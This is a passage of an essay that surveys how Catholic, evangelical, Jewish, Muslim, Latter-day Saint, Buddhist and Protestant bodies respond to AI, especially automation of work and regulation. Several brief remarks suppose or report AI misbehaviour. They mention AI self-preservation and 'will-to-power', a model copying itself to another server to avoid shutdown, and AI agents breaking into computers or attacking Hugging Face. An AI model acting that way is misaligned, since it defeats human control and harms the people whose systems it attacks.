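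In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) moved the emphasis from the wage to the worker. He distinguished work in the objective sense, meaning what people produce and the tools they use (paragraph 5), from work in the subjective sense, meaning the person who does it (paragraph 6). He put the person first, writing that work is "for man" and not man "for work". On this view, a street sweeper's job and a surgeon's both have dignity because a person does them. He added that a person achieves fulfilment through work and in a sense becomes "more a human being" (paragraph 9).

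In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote about automation as well as factories. He listed automation first among the changes that might affect work as much as the industrial revolution had, and warned that millions of skilled workers might lose their jobs, "at least for a time" (paragraph 1). He called technology an ally, but wrote that it becomes almost an enemy when it takes away a worker's satisfaction and responsibility, or the job itself (paragraph 5). He also expected unemployment among graduates when more people have degrees and fewer employers want them (paragraph 8), which is close to what young office workers fear now.

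The two popes' demands overlap a good deal:

| Subject | Leo XIII, 1891 | John Paul II, 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Enough to support a frugal worker (45) | Enough to support a family, through wages or allowances (19) |
| Hours and rest | Hours within the worker's strength, and Sundays off (41, 42) | At least Sundays off, and a yearly holiday (19) |
| Health | The law may step in when work endangers it (36) | Safe workplaces, and cheap or free medical care (19) |
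| Unions | Workers have a natural right to form them (49, 51) | The same right, and a right to strike within limits (20) |
| Hardship and unemployment | Mutual aid societies and private foundations (48) | Benefits a family can live on, and planning to create jobs (18) |

John Paul II gave the state a larger role than Leo XIII did, so Catholics can cite a pope in support of either small government or a jobs programme. Leo XIII wanted the law to go no further than was needed to remedy a problem (paragraph 36), and preferred boards and associations to officials for settling matters such as working hours (paragraph 45). John Paul II held the state mainly responsible for planning that gives everyone who can work a suitable job, though he ruled out "onesided centralization" (paragraph 18).

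Most of these demands assume that employers need workers. Leo XIII says so explicitly in paragraph 19: "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". A minimum wage doesn't help someone whom no one would hire at any wage, and workers can't put pressure on a company by striking if it has already replaced them. Unions, fair wages and limits on hours would all lose much of their effect if AI became good enough to run a business without staff.

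John Paul II also argues that only human beings work, and that when a machine seems to be working, the person supervising it is still the proper subject of the work (paragraph 5). This made sense for someone minding a loom or a robot arm, but it is hard to apply to a claims office where AI agents handle everything unsupervised.

Leo XIII's views on property would apply better to an automated economy. He wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners, partly to narrow the gap between a class that controls trade because it is rich and a class with nothing (paragraphs 46 and 47). He was thinking of land, but the same argument would support giving workers shares in the companies that automate their jobs, since dividends don't depend on whether the company needs the shareholder's labour. Catholics who write about AI could use this argument more.

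Leo XIV presents *Magnifica Humanitas* as a continuation of the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (paragraphs 3 and 4). A part of chapter four, on "the dignity of work at a time of digital transition", covers unemployment, an economy that values dignity, and the prospects of families and young people. In paragraph 5 he asks for regulation that can uphold justice, and notes that the private companies now driving technology have more resources than many governments. That makes the state's job harder than it was in 1891, when governments could inspect factories.

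Leo XIV's most useful image for the subject of work may be in paragraph 8, where he contrasts the biblical story of Nehemiah with the Tower of Babel. Nehemiah returns to a ruined Jerusalem and, instead of imposing a solution, gives each family a section of the wall to rebuild. In Leo XIV's reading, the city recovers through shared responsibility. A contractor with better equipment might have finished the wall sooner, but the families would have had no part in rebuilding it.

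A critique on the website Catholic Stand praises the treatment of AI in Leo XIV's encyclical but finds its chapter on work disappointing. The critic complains that after rejecting the idea that a full life means "having more" (paragraph 112), the pope "retreats into the familiar grammar" of the two older encyclicals. This complaint is reasonable if AI is a new kind of problem for labour, but the older encyclicals' approach may be good enough if AI mostly repeats what machines did to weavers.

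### Article 7 of the 2019 evangelical statement

Article 7 of the ERLC's 2019 statement defines work to include not only "commercial activity" but also "the many ways that human beings serve each other". By this definition, a grandmother who looks after her daughter's children is working, and so is a man who lives on dividends and coaches a youth football team.

Under the article, churches have a responsibility to help care for people who lose their jobs. They should also encourage employers, governments and others to invest in people, so that they can continue to make "vocational contributions". This is a weak request, and the signers do not say how much governments should spend or on what. They more clearly reject the ideas that a person's worth is reducible to an economic contribution and that humanity should treat AI as grounds for giving up work and living "lives of pure leisure", even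 if society becomes rich enough to allow it.

Most arguments about automation are about people who cannot afford to lose a job. In their denial about leisure, the signers instead argue that a society rich enough to stop working should not do so. The ERLC's *What just happened?*, a short summary of the statement, quotes the denial about worth but omits the one about leisure.

The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* ridiculed the article's objection to lives of pure leisure: "God demands that we work, work, work, even if we don't have to!" This is unfair, because the article also calls for a healthy balance of labour and rest and counts unpaid service as work. Someone who spent her days painting, visiting her neighbours and teaching a nephew to read would not be living a life of pure leisure in the signers' sense. They object to a life that is of no use to anyone else. But the magazine is right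 that the rule depends on a religious premise, and a person who harms nobody and wants to spend thirty years fishing may fairly ask why he should accept it.

The signers cite Isaiah 65, in which God promises a new heaven and a new earth. People there still build houses and plant vineyards, but they get to live in the houses and eat the fruit. The passage describes work without exploitation, which is why the signers do not look forward to the end of work even in a perfect world.

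The commission's 2025 guide for churches applies these ideas to cases. In one, a business executive, a communications professional and a school principal feel pressure to bring more AI into their workplaces. The guide suggests honest discussion with employers about what the tools are good for, and tells Christian leaders to push back when efficiency turns colleagues into "cogs in a wheel". In another, a young pastor wants an AI assistant because he can't afford a human one. The guide says this can be a great use of AI, but asks him to check whether it would displace a volunteer who could have learned something by helping. Few secular discussions of automation would consider that loss, because the volunteer is unpaid.

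### A town whose lost wages the state replaces

In a hypothetical county town of 20,000 people, 3,000 work in offices at an insurer's claims centre, the county records department, and accounting and law firms. Within two years AI does all of this work. The state then pays each of the 3,000 their old salary, adjusted for inflation, until they retire, and nobody loses their house.

John Paul II would have approved of the payments, because he considered unemployment benefits a duty, but he would still have counted the town's 3,000 people as unemployed. He calls unemployment an evil "in all cases" (paragraph 18), whether or not it makes anyone poor. The claims handler has lost a responsibility and a way of contributing to the common good (paragraph 10). He would have wanted the government to keep planning for other suitable jobs and to leave room for local firms and groups to create them. A Catholic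 who took Leo XIII's view of property would also notice that the 3,000 now depend on payments the legislature could withdraw, while the insurer owns the system that replaced them.

Evangelicals who follow Article 7 would first consider how the claims handler spends her days. If she has taken over the food bank, she is still working in their sense, and the payments made that possible. If she watches television all day, the state has funded the life of pure leisure that they reject. They would want her church to stay close to her and the government to invest in her abilities, but the article doesn't require her to have a paid job. Article 7 is therefore probably easier than *Laborem Exercens* to reconcile with income without employment, although the article's sentence about leisure sounds hostile to it.

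Someone with Luther's idea of calling would look at what the neighbours need. The town has run out of paid office jobs, but there is still useful work to do, because it has old people who live alone and children who can't read well. The government could pay people to do some of this work. It would have to choose tasks that somebody wants done, because a made-up job would give the handler a place to go each morning without making her useful to anyone.

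These answers all assume that she has lost something, and she may not agree. The New Republic's *Pope Leo’s Vital Message About Work in the Age of AI* observes that many very rich people keep working because it gives their lives meaning, which the economist John Maynard Keynes did not anticipate when he predicted the end of most work. This is some evidence that people want more from work than money. It also offers mild reassurance that people who no longer need to work will not all become idle. But rich people who keep working can choose what they do and tend to have had interesting jobs, whereas some of the 3,000 will be delighted to leave theirs.

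A person can miss out on part of her purpose without noticing, so the religious claim does not depend on how the handler feels. A church can act on that belief by inviting her to help with something. A government whose citizens hold different faiths or none can better justify responding to losses that people themselves report, such as loneliness or boredom.

The research published in 2026 does not establish displacement on a scale close to this town's. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds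 little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.

If the damage falls mainly on people whom firms never hire, replacing lost wages is the wrong policy even on purely financial grounds, because a 20-year-old in the town who would have started at the claims centre next year has no wage to replace. John Paul II thought unemployment was especially painful for young people who had trained for work and were ready to take on responsibility (paragraph 18).

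### Whether "virtually all religious traditions" warn against a world without work

In their 2025 letter to President Trump, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, the evangelical leaders wrote that "virtually all religious traditions" warn against "a world where work is no longer necessary", but they cited no text from any tradition. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that religions disapprove of idleness, which has plenty of evidence.

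The Rule of Saint Benedict, which has governed many Western monasteries since the sixth century, calls idleness the enemy of the soul and prescribes hours of manual labour. Paul tells the Thessalonians that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. The Mishnah, the early collection of Jewish law, comes closest to the evangelicals' claim. In it, Rabbi Eliezer rules that a wife who brings a hundred servants into her marriage must still work with wool, even though her work is no longer necessary, because idleness leads to immorality. Another rabbi worries that idleness harms the mind.

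Crisis Magazine's *Musk’s AI Invents New Work for Idle Hands to Do* makes a similar argument against Elon Musk, who said that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and that people could still work for personal satisfaction. It refers to a 2021 article in the same magazine which argued, citing *Laborem Exercens*, that choosing not to work is a sin. For most of history, though, a healthy adult who refused to work lived off somebody else's labour, and that seems to be a large part of what annoyed Paul. If machines grew the food, an idle man would no longer be taking it from anyone, so the objection would have to rest entirely on what idleness does to him.

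Other teachings point away from the evangelicals' claim:

- The Sabbath commandment tells people to work for six days as well as to rest on the seventh, so it does not recommend a life without work. But the Mishnah also looks forward to a day that will be "all Sabbath", and Augustine ends *The City of God* with a Sabbath that has no evening. Both treat endless rest as something to hope for. Isaiah's vineyards suggest a different hope, and Christians have never settled on one picture.
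- In Luke's Gospel, Martha does the housework while her sister Mary sits and listens to Jesus, and Jesus says that Mary has chosen the better part. Aquinas used the story to argue that the contemplative life is in itself better than the active one. Even Benedict's monks were to put nothing before their prayers together.
- Theravada Buddhist monks live on alms, and their rules forbid them to dig the soil. In an early Buddhist text a farmer tells the Buddha to plough and sow if he wants to eat, and the Buddha replies that he does plough, with faith as his seed.

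A defender of the letter could say that prayer and meditation are also work, and monks would agree that they are demanding. But if they count as work, people would still have plenty to do after machines took over all farming and clerical work, and they might have more time for the work monks value most.

Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* is the most awkward text for the argument that people would be worse off if they didn't have to work. He writes that even without the Fall people would not have been wholly idle, but bodily labour would have been their "free choice" and "delight" (paragraph 17). Work became compulsory as part of the punishment. His Eden, where people work without having to, sounds rather like Musk's prediction. In the next paragraph he condemns those who promise the poor "undisturbed repose", on the grounds that they are lying, because hardship will last as long as life on earth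 does. He doesn't say that repose would be bad for people if they could have it.

"Virtually all" is therefore wrong, at least as a description of what these traditions teach about necessity. It is safer to say that many of them warn against idleness, and that several treat freedom from toil as a blessing if people use it well. This claim would be less forceful in a letter to a president, but it would direct attention to what people do with their time.

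### Remedies for displaced workers

Popes, pastors and church bodies have backed most of the remedies economists discuss. Which remedies make sense depends largely on how much paid work AI leaves for people.

Retraining makes sense if AI creates some jobs while removing others. John Paul II mentioned the need for it in 1981, and Article 7's call to invest in people suggests the same. *Work, Play, Reality*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, casts doubt on whether anyone can count on new jobs to replace the old ones this time. A 50-year-old claims handler who spent two years retraining as a bookkeeper would have wasted them if AI took over bookkeeping while she was studying.

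Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. Leo XIII thought rest should match the wear and tear of the job (paragraph 42), and Pope Francis proposed a shorter working day in a message to grassroots movements in October 2021. If AI took half of everybody's tasks, an office of ten could keep all ten people part-time, though someone would have to make up the missing pay. Shorter hours would not help a town where AI had taken all the tasks. Of all the remedies, this one fits best with the Sabbath, since people would keep their work and gain time for other things.

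Wage support has the strongest backing in Catholic teaching. John Paul II derives the duty to pay unemployment benefits from the principle that the goods of the earth are for everyone's use, which makes the benefits a right rather than a kindness (paragraph 18). He also wanted grants for mothers who devote themselves to their families (paragraph 19). Such grants could easily be extended to a son who gives up his job to look after a father with dementia, and evangelicals who accept Article 7's definition of work would have reason to support that. This scheme would cost more to run than simply posting cheques, because an official would have to decide what counts as care.

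A universal basic income would go to everyone, including the 20-year-old whom nobody hired. Martin Luther King Jr., a Baptist minister, called for a guaranteed income in 1967, and Francis backed a basic income in the same 2021 message. Francis had written in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that financial help for the poor should be provisional, and that the real aim was a dignified life through work (paragraph 128). He could hold both views if the income supported people whose work earns them little, such as carers and street vendors. The institute at Oxford questions whether automation would create enough wealth to fund the payments. Much automation is what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so innovation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. If AI turns out like that, it could eliminate jobs without producing the money for a basic income.

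Religious leaders have also asked for limits on replacing human workers. Francis wrote in the same paragraph of *Laudato Si'* that the goal should not be for technology to replace more and more human work. The ERLC's guide advises churches to use AI to assist people in ministry rather than replace them, and to choose a human artist's work over a machine's whenever they can. A church can follow that advice with little effect on anyone else, but a law that stopped an insurer from automating its claims would raise the price of insurance for the whole town, and the insurer might move. Limits are easier to defend in jobs where people value human contact in itself, such as hospice chaplaincy and perhaps primary school teaching.

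Sol (2026) reported in *Conscientious AI objectors* that, after *Magnifica Humanitas*, human resources departments were preparing for employees to request religious exemptions from using AI. Leo XIV gives such requests little support, since he writes that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity (paragraph 4). But under American law, the test is whether the employee's own belief is sincere, regardless of the pope's view, and an employer must normally accommodate it unless the burden on the business would be substantial. An exemption lets employees refuse to use AI, but it does not stop their employer from replacing them with it.

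## Jewish, Muslim, Latter-day Saint, Buddhist and mainline Protestant positions

Jews, Muslims and Buddhists have no central authority to issue a single position on AI, so their statements come from legal committees, individual clergy and new campaign groups. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the Episcopal Church have governing bodies, and both have backed particular laws.

### Judaism: golems and goring oxen

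Jewish arguments about artificial beings often refer to the golem, a man made by other men. In the Talmud, a collection of early rabbinic debate, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no reply, concludes that a colleague made him and orders him back to dust. In a much later legend, a rabbi in Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews and has to stop it when it runs wild. The Talmudic story has mattered more in Jewish law than this later legend about loss of control.

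Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, decided that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He reasoned that Zeira, a rabbi in the Talmud, would not have destroyed a golem if it had a religious use, and that the biblical ban on murder covers only people who formed inside another person. The signers of the December 2026 statement against AI personhood, some of them Jewish, make a similar distinction when they call AI systems "made, not born". Zeira recognised the golem because it did not speak, a test that would not identify a chatbot.

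The Conservative movement, which stands between Reform and Orthodox Judaism, has a formal ruling on AI. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asked which principles of halakhah, or Jewish law, should apply to machines that make ethical choices. The movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved his answer 18–0. The blogger The Ruminative Rabbi (2019) calls the committee the movement's highest legal authority, though a congregation's rabbi may still rule differently.

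In *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* (2019), Nevins looked for precedents in the biblical laws of damage, which separate the harm a person does with his own body from the harm his property does. In Exodus 21, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death is liable only if the ox had gored before and the owner knew this but failed to pen it in. By this reasoning, a company whose AI agents had already broken into someone else's computers would be far more to blame if they did it again.

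Part of the ruling relies on an outdated description of machines. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), Nevins wrote that autonomous machines could not set independent goals or refuse orders, and that whipping a self-driving car would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. Chatbots now refuse requests every day, and agents choose many of their own intermediate goals. Nevins later admitted, in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years.

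Nevins's conclusion still holds fairly well despite the change. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on his website, he holds that machines may help people with major decisions but that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. Jewish law likewise makes an owner pay for damage done by his ox, even though the ox too has a will of its own. Nevins was writing for Jews who want to keep Jewish law, but legislators could use his condition to stop hospitals from letting software withdraw a patient's treatment unless a doctor made the decision.

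Orthodox rabbis disagree about how much is at stake. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, Student (2026) compares AI to the metalworking that appears early in Genesis and argues that every other conclusion follows from AI being a tool. That premise supports fewer conclusions than he suggests, since dynamite is a tool and governments still license it. Mois Navon, a rabbi formerly in a senior position at the driving-technology company Mobileye, also regards AI as a machine. According to ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), he told the founders of Anthropic that if they believed their model Claude was human, they were in effect employing slaves. He does not share the fear of catastrophe from AI agents.

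Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis are more hostile to AI. In *The Jewish Case Against AI*, Byron (2026) reports that they see it as a threat to the entire social fabric. Haredi communities already restrict their members' use of smartphones and the internet, so they can act on this fear without the state's help.

Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains that Jewish classes and sermons have dwelt on philosophical questions, such as what it means to be human. He wants Jews to work out what would protect humanity and then campaign for it. The complaint is fair, because a Jew can be certain that Claude is not human and still have no view on whether the government should test it before release.

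### Islam: trusteeship and permission with conditions

Islamic arguments about technology often begin from trusteeship. In the Quran, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or trustee, on the earth (2:30). He also offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. Human beings accept it, and the verse calls them unjust and ignorant (33:72). If God gave this trust to people, they cannot hand it to a machine and stop answering for the results. Southern Baptists hold a similar view of stewardship.

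The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is probably the most authoritative Muslim text on AI. The academy is a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an alliance of 57 states, though its rulings do not bind national courts. Meeting in Doha in May 2025, the jurists ruled that people may develop and use AI by default, on six conditions:

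- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights.
- It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The default comes from a general rule of Islamic law that things are allowed unless there is evidence against them. This puts the burden of proof on whoever objects, whereas the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want it on the developer. The conditions shift some of the burden to the developer, because a system that nobody could control would presumably fail the tests of harm and security. But the jurists do not say who should apply those tests, or whether a developer must pass them before building anything.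 They do not mention superintelligence or jobs.

Some of the conditions would be troubling as laws. A US ban on AI output that insults religion would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and a government that dislikes criticism can call a dissident's chatbot a threat to national security. The jurists also recommended studying whether AI may have legal personality, though the Muslims who signed the personhood statement consider that question closed.

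Governments took a more direct part in ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). ICESCO is the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, and SDAIA is the Saudi authority for data and AI. Fifty-three of ICESCO's member countries approved the charter in March 2025, two months before the jurists met. Its supporters say it makes up for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values. Approving a charter is not the same as passing a law, but unlike the jurists, these governments can pass laws.

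### Latter-day Saint teaching on agency

The apostles who lead the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints can set its guidance without a vote of congregations. In December 2025 the church added a section on AI to its General Handbook. According to the church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members may use AI for research, editing and translation, but it cannot replace the spiritual work of preparing a talk or a blessing. Local leaders should not rely on it when members need medical, financial or legal advice. The guidance applies to church life and includes no requests to governments.

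Latter-day Saints deny that a machine could be intelligent in the full sense because their scripture teaches that intelligence, which it defines as "light and truth", "was not created or made, neither indeed can be". Richardson, in *Elder Gerrit W. Gong*, reports that Gong, the apostle who speaks most often about AI, used this definition in November 2025 to argue that nobody can manufacture true intelligence. Catholics and Baptists believe that God made the human mind, but Latter-day Saints teach that the mind in its most basic form has always existed, so engineers could hardly build one. Like the Catholic distinction between kinds of intelligence, this teaching does not indicate what an AI system can do.

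The doctrine of moral agency matters more for policy. Agency is the God-given freedom to choose between good and evil, and in Latter-day Saint scripture Satan rebelled by trying to destroy it. An AI that made everyone behave well by deciding for them would therefore resemble Satan's plan, even if the results were pleasant. In January 2024, the apostle David Bednar warned that AI could "diminish and suffocate your moral agency", as quoted in the Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026).

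Gong has come closer than most church leaders to describing loss of control. He told a summit in Athens in May 2026 that AI might equal or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years (Church News, 2026). He asked designers to preserve people's ability to pause before decisions and to curb AI's tendencies towards "will-to-power" and "self-preservation". His main remedy is a set of tests, developed with researchers at four religious universities, that measure how well AI systems represent faith and ethics. The tests would help someone who asks a chatbot about Islam, but a model could pass them and still copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down.

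Gong trusts neither "profit-motivated technology companies nor politically motivated governments" to set AI's moral compass. In *AI is not value–neutral* (2026), he argues that somebody has to decide even what "neutral" means. This is a reason to involve more people in the decision, but it doesn't show that governments should leave safety alone. He has been vaguer about automation. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (2026) quotes his hope that people will contribute with meaning "in a world of transformed work", but includes no proposal for people left without work.

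### Two AI bills in Utah

Latter-day Saints have influenced AI law most in Utah, where they are the largest religious group. Politico's *How The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints Found Itself* (2026) describes Utah as the first state to regulate generative AI. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican and a Latter-day Saint, led that effort in 2024. The regulation required companies to disclose their use of the technology and created a state office of AI policy.

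In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a stronger bill, HB 286. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for public safety and child protection and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. The White House called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" in *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February. Within days the majority leader of the Utah House set the bill aside, according to Utah Public Radio (2026), and it never received a final vote.

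Fiefia told Politico that Congress had done nothing, and that he could not tell constituents he had failed to act because a federal official didn't want him to. This is an argument from subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching. Medlir Mema also defended the bill. He directs Organized Intelligence, which promotes Latter-day Saint perspectives on AI but is not part of the church.

The church itself publicly supported a narrower bill, SB 256, on deepfakes. It normally stays out of politics but reserves the right to speak on issues with "significant moral consequences", and Deseret News (2026) says it did so here. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church-backed A.I. bill would make it easier to sue* (2026) reports that the church helped to craft the bill, which removes Utah's requirement that anyone suing over a fake video prove either a financial loss or a commercial use of their image.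 The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), requires the victim to notify the publisher first, and the publisher then owes only actual damages if the content comes down within ten days. The bill tracker PRIA lists the bill as signed and effective from 6 May 2026.

The church had its own interest in the bill, since a fake video of an apostle could damage it without costing it money. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning group, warned that powerful plaintiffs could use weak cases to force people into settlements. The bill has exceptions for news, scholarship and parody, but a student sued over a joke video would still have to pay a lawyer to prove it was parody, and the church can afford better lawyers.

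Kirk Cullimore, the state senate's majority leader, sponsored SB 256, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House also addressed its objection to HB 286 to him. SB 256 holds people responsible for a particular fake after it has done harm, whereas HB 286 would have required AI companies to disclose their safety plans in advance, which is much closer to what people worried about loss of control want. Politico found no other state AI bill that the administration had opposed so directly. The church's support helped SB 256 pass, but nobody can know whether it would have saved HB 286.

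Utah's leaders describe their approach as "pro-human AI". The state is also exploring whether chatbots could replace up to 2,000 employees who answer its phone lines. One official says these workers could move directly into more effective work for the state. If they do, "pro-human" will have applied to jobs as well as to children's safety.

### Buddhism: suffering and intention

The Buddha taught that craving causes suffering. In this view, an app that trains people to want one more video harms them even if they never complain. He also defined karma by intention, so Buddhists would judge that a company acted badly if it released a model early out of greed, even if nothing went wrong. A regulator or a court would probably not notice until something did go wrong.

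Peter Hershock, who wrote *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*, objects to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human interests and values. He told Religion News Service that aligning AI with human interests is "the worst thing possible", and pointed to war, domestic violence and hunger as evidence of what humans do (*A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*, 2025). This is a good objection to giving greedy people an obedient superintelligence, but it is less useful as advice to engineers, because ignoring human wishes would not make a system compassionate.

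Thomas Doctor, who directs a research institute in Nepal, suggests training AI on something like the bodhisattva vow, a promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life. But developers who cannot reliably give a system a simple goal would not find it any easier to give it a vow. Concern for all sentient life would also extend to an AI that could suffer, whether or not it was a person.

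Chris Scammell, a former executive at an AI safety company, is not persuaded by Doctor's plan and would rather help many people understand the problem. In August 2025 he and Hershock helped found the Buddhism & AI Initiative, with initial funding from the Future of Life Institute. The founders spoke with more than fifty Buddhist leaders, AI professionals and others. They planned to map existing work and agree on a vision before funding projects. An earlier outline, *Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI*, included the idea of a joint statement by Buddhist communities around the world.

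Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who used to develop AI for Singapore's government, told Religion News Service that Buddhists have no body like the Vatican to speak for them and that she sees no urgent need for a defining document. Waiting leaves decisions about AI to others. Travagnin (2026) observes in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists mostly use AI and have put far less effort into shaping it.

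Buddhist organisations that discuss policy tend to do so in general terms. At a conference of the International Buddhist Confederation, reported by ThePrint, panellists proposed the Middle Path, the Buddha's route between indulgence and self-denial, as a framework for AI. As a guide to regulation, it would rule out a total ban and a complete absence of rules, but little else. Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto groups also signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima in July 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Eastern faiths unite in push for ethical AI* (2024). Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* lists Hinduism among the faiths represented there.

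The best-known Buddhist argument about work comes from the economist E. F. Schumacher. In his 1960s essay "Buddhist Economics", he wrote that work should produce what people need, develop their abilities, and free them from self-centredness by joining them in a common task. He distinguished tools that extend a worker's skill from machines that take over the skilled part of the work and leave the worker the rest. AI image generators fit the second description when illustrators are left to correct their output.

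### Mainline Protestants

The Episcopal Church has asked governments for more than any other tradition in this group. Its governing body, the General Convention, has one house of bishops and one of clergy and lay deputies, and both must agree to pass a resolution. In June 2024 they agreed to resolution D017. *A Summary of Actions of the 81st General Convention* (Episcopal Church, 2024) lists the resolution's final status as "Concurred", while many others passed only "as Amended".

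Through D017, whose text is in The Episcopal Church's *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the convention told the church's lobbying office to support policies that would:

- regulate the data used to train AI, to protect creators' rights and people's privacy;
- restrict or regulate AI that influences elections, and restrict uses that infringe civil rights;
- restrict or ban deepfakes for fraud, defamation and sexual exploitation;
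- support workers harmed by AI, for example through retraining and rules on workplace monitoring;
- regulate AI in the hands of armies and police.

Southern Baptist lobbyists have a resolution that calls on leaders to regulate with care, while Episcopal lobbyists have a list they can check a bill against. The Episcopal lobbyists also have fairly clear instructions on preemption, because their convention asked them to support policies at the local, state and national levels. A moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them would remove one of those levels.

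D017 addressed generative AI as people knew it in 2024 and does not mention superintelligence or systems that escape control. The closest it comes is asking companies to build in safety measures and carry out independent ethical reviews. Its supporters correctly predicted that AI would probably be "radically different" by the next convention, in 2027. A group in western Washington wants that convention to take up the Episcopal Church in Western Washington's *A Call to the Church for Action* (2025), which would put the church on record against language models in sermons, prayers and pastoral care, partly because of their effects on mentally ill people and on the climate.

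The Church of England has a more direct route to legislation because 26 of its bishops sit in the House of Lords, where they can vote on a bill without waiting for their church to agree on it. Its bishops have acted on AI as individuals. Steven Croft, as Bishop of Oxford, served on the Lords committee that proposed in 2018 that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. Justin Welby signed the Rome Call in 2024, while Archbishop of Canterbury. At the Athens summit Martin Warner, another bishop in the Lords, said that wisdom teaches people about limits and that AI is alarming because it has none.

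The World Council of Churches brings together Protestant and Orthodox churches from most of the world, but its decisions do not bind them. In June 2023, its central committee adopted a statement on the unregulated development of AI. The council has also campaigned against fully autonomous weapons.

### Agreement on responsibility, disagreement about the state

Leaders in all these traditions think people must answer for what their machines do, which counts against any company that blames its model. But this principle concerns who is to blame after harm has happened. Someone who fears extinction needs rules that prevent it, since nobody would be left to hold the developer responsible.

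The main official texts do not address whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Conservative rabbis, the jurists in Doha and the Episcopal convention had finished their work before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Gong discussed AGI two months before the attack, and asked for machines with better values, not for fewer machines. Most of these leaders worry more about deception, loss of judgement and misuse, which their members have already encountered, than about superintelligence.

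These groups say less about the automation of work than about the dangers of AI, and only the Episcopalians have put forward policies on it. Muslim jurists could have derived a position on work from the idea of trusteeship. The Latter-day Saints could have derived one from agency, since people who depend entirely on a company or a government for their income have fewer real choices.

The traditions differ most over the role of government. Episcopalians want regulation at every level of government, while Gong distrusts both governments and companies, and his church has backed a law that lets individuals sue. The Doha jurists set conditions that a Muslim government could enforce, while many Buddhists would start with the developer's mind, which no government can inspect. A tradition's demands are also a poor guide to what it gets. Mainline Protestants outnumber Latter-day Saints in the United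 States by about five to one, but Latter-day Saints are concentrated in Utah, where legislators listen to their church.

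## The 2025 evangelical letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025 a group of Christian leaders published *Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership*, an open letter urging President Trump to win the AI race without building machines that nobody could control. Two pastors with long-standing access to him, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, led the effort. The letter's main request was for an advisory council, which Trump does not appear to have created. Moore has since signed much stronger demands.

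### Moore, Rodriguez and the other signers

Johnnie Moore (not Russell Moore, the Christianity Today columnist) is president of the Congress of Christian Leaders and founded Kairos, a public relations firm. Rodriguez is pastor of New Season, a megachurch in Sacramento, and president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference (NHCLC). Time reported that Moore served on Trump's evangelical executive board during the first presidential campaign and that Rodriguez spoke at the 2017 inauguration. Both men have also held advisory roles under Democratic presidents, according to NewsBusters' *'Divine Providence' Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025).

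Other Latino Christians dispute how many people Rodriguez represents. Religion News Service's *Over 100 Latino Christian Leaders Say Trump Adviser Samuel Rodriguez's Reach* (2026) describes a statement accusing him and the news media of exaggerating his reach. A biography he gave to Christianity Today said he represented "millions of Christians worldwide". His organisation replied that it was confident it spoke for most of the seven to nine million Hispanic evangelicals in the United States, but would not give a membership figure. The dispute was about immigration, not AI. One of the critics, Gabriel Salguero, had signed a statement on AI with Moore five months earlier.

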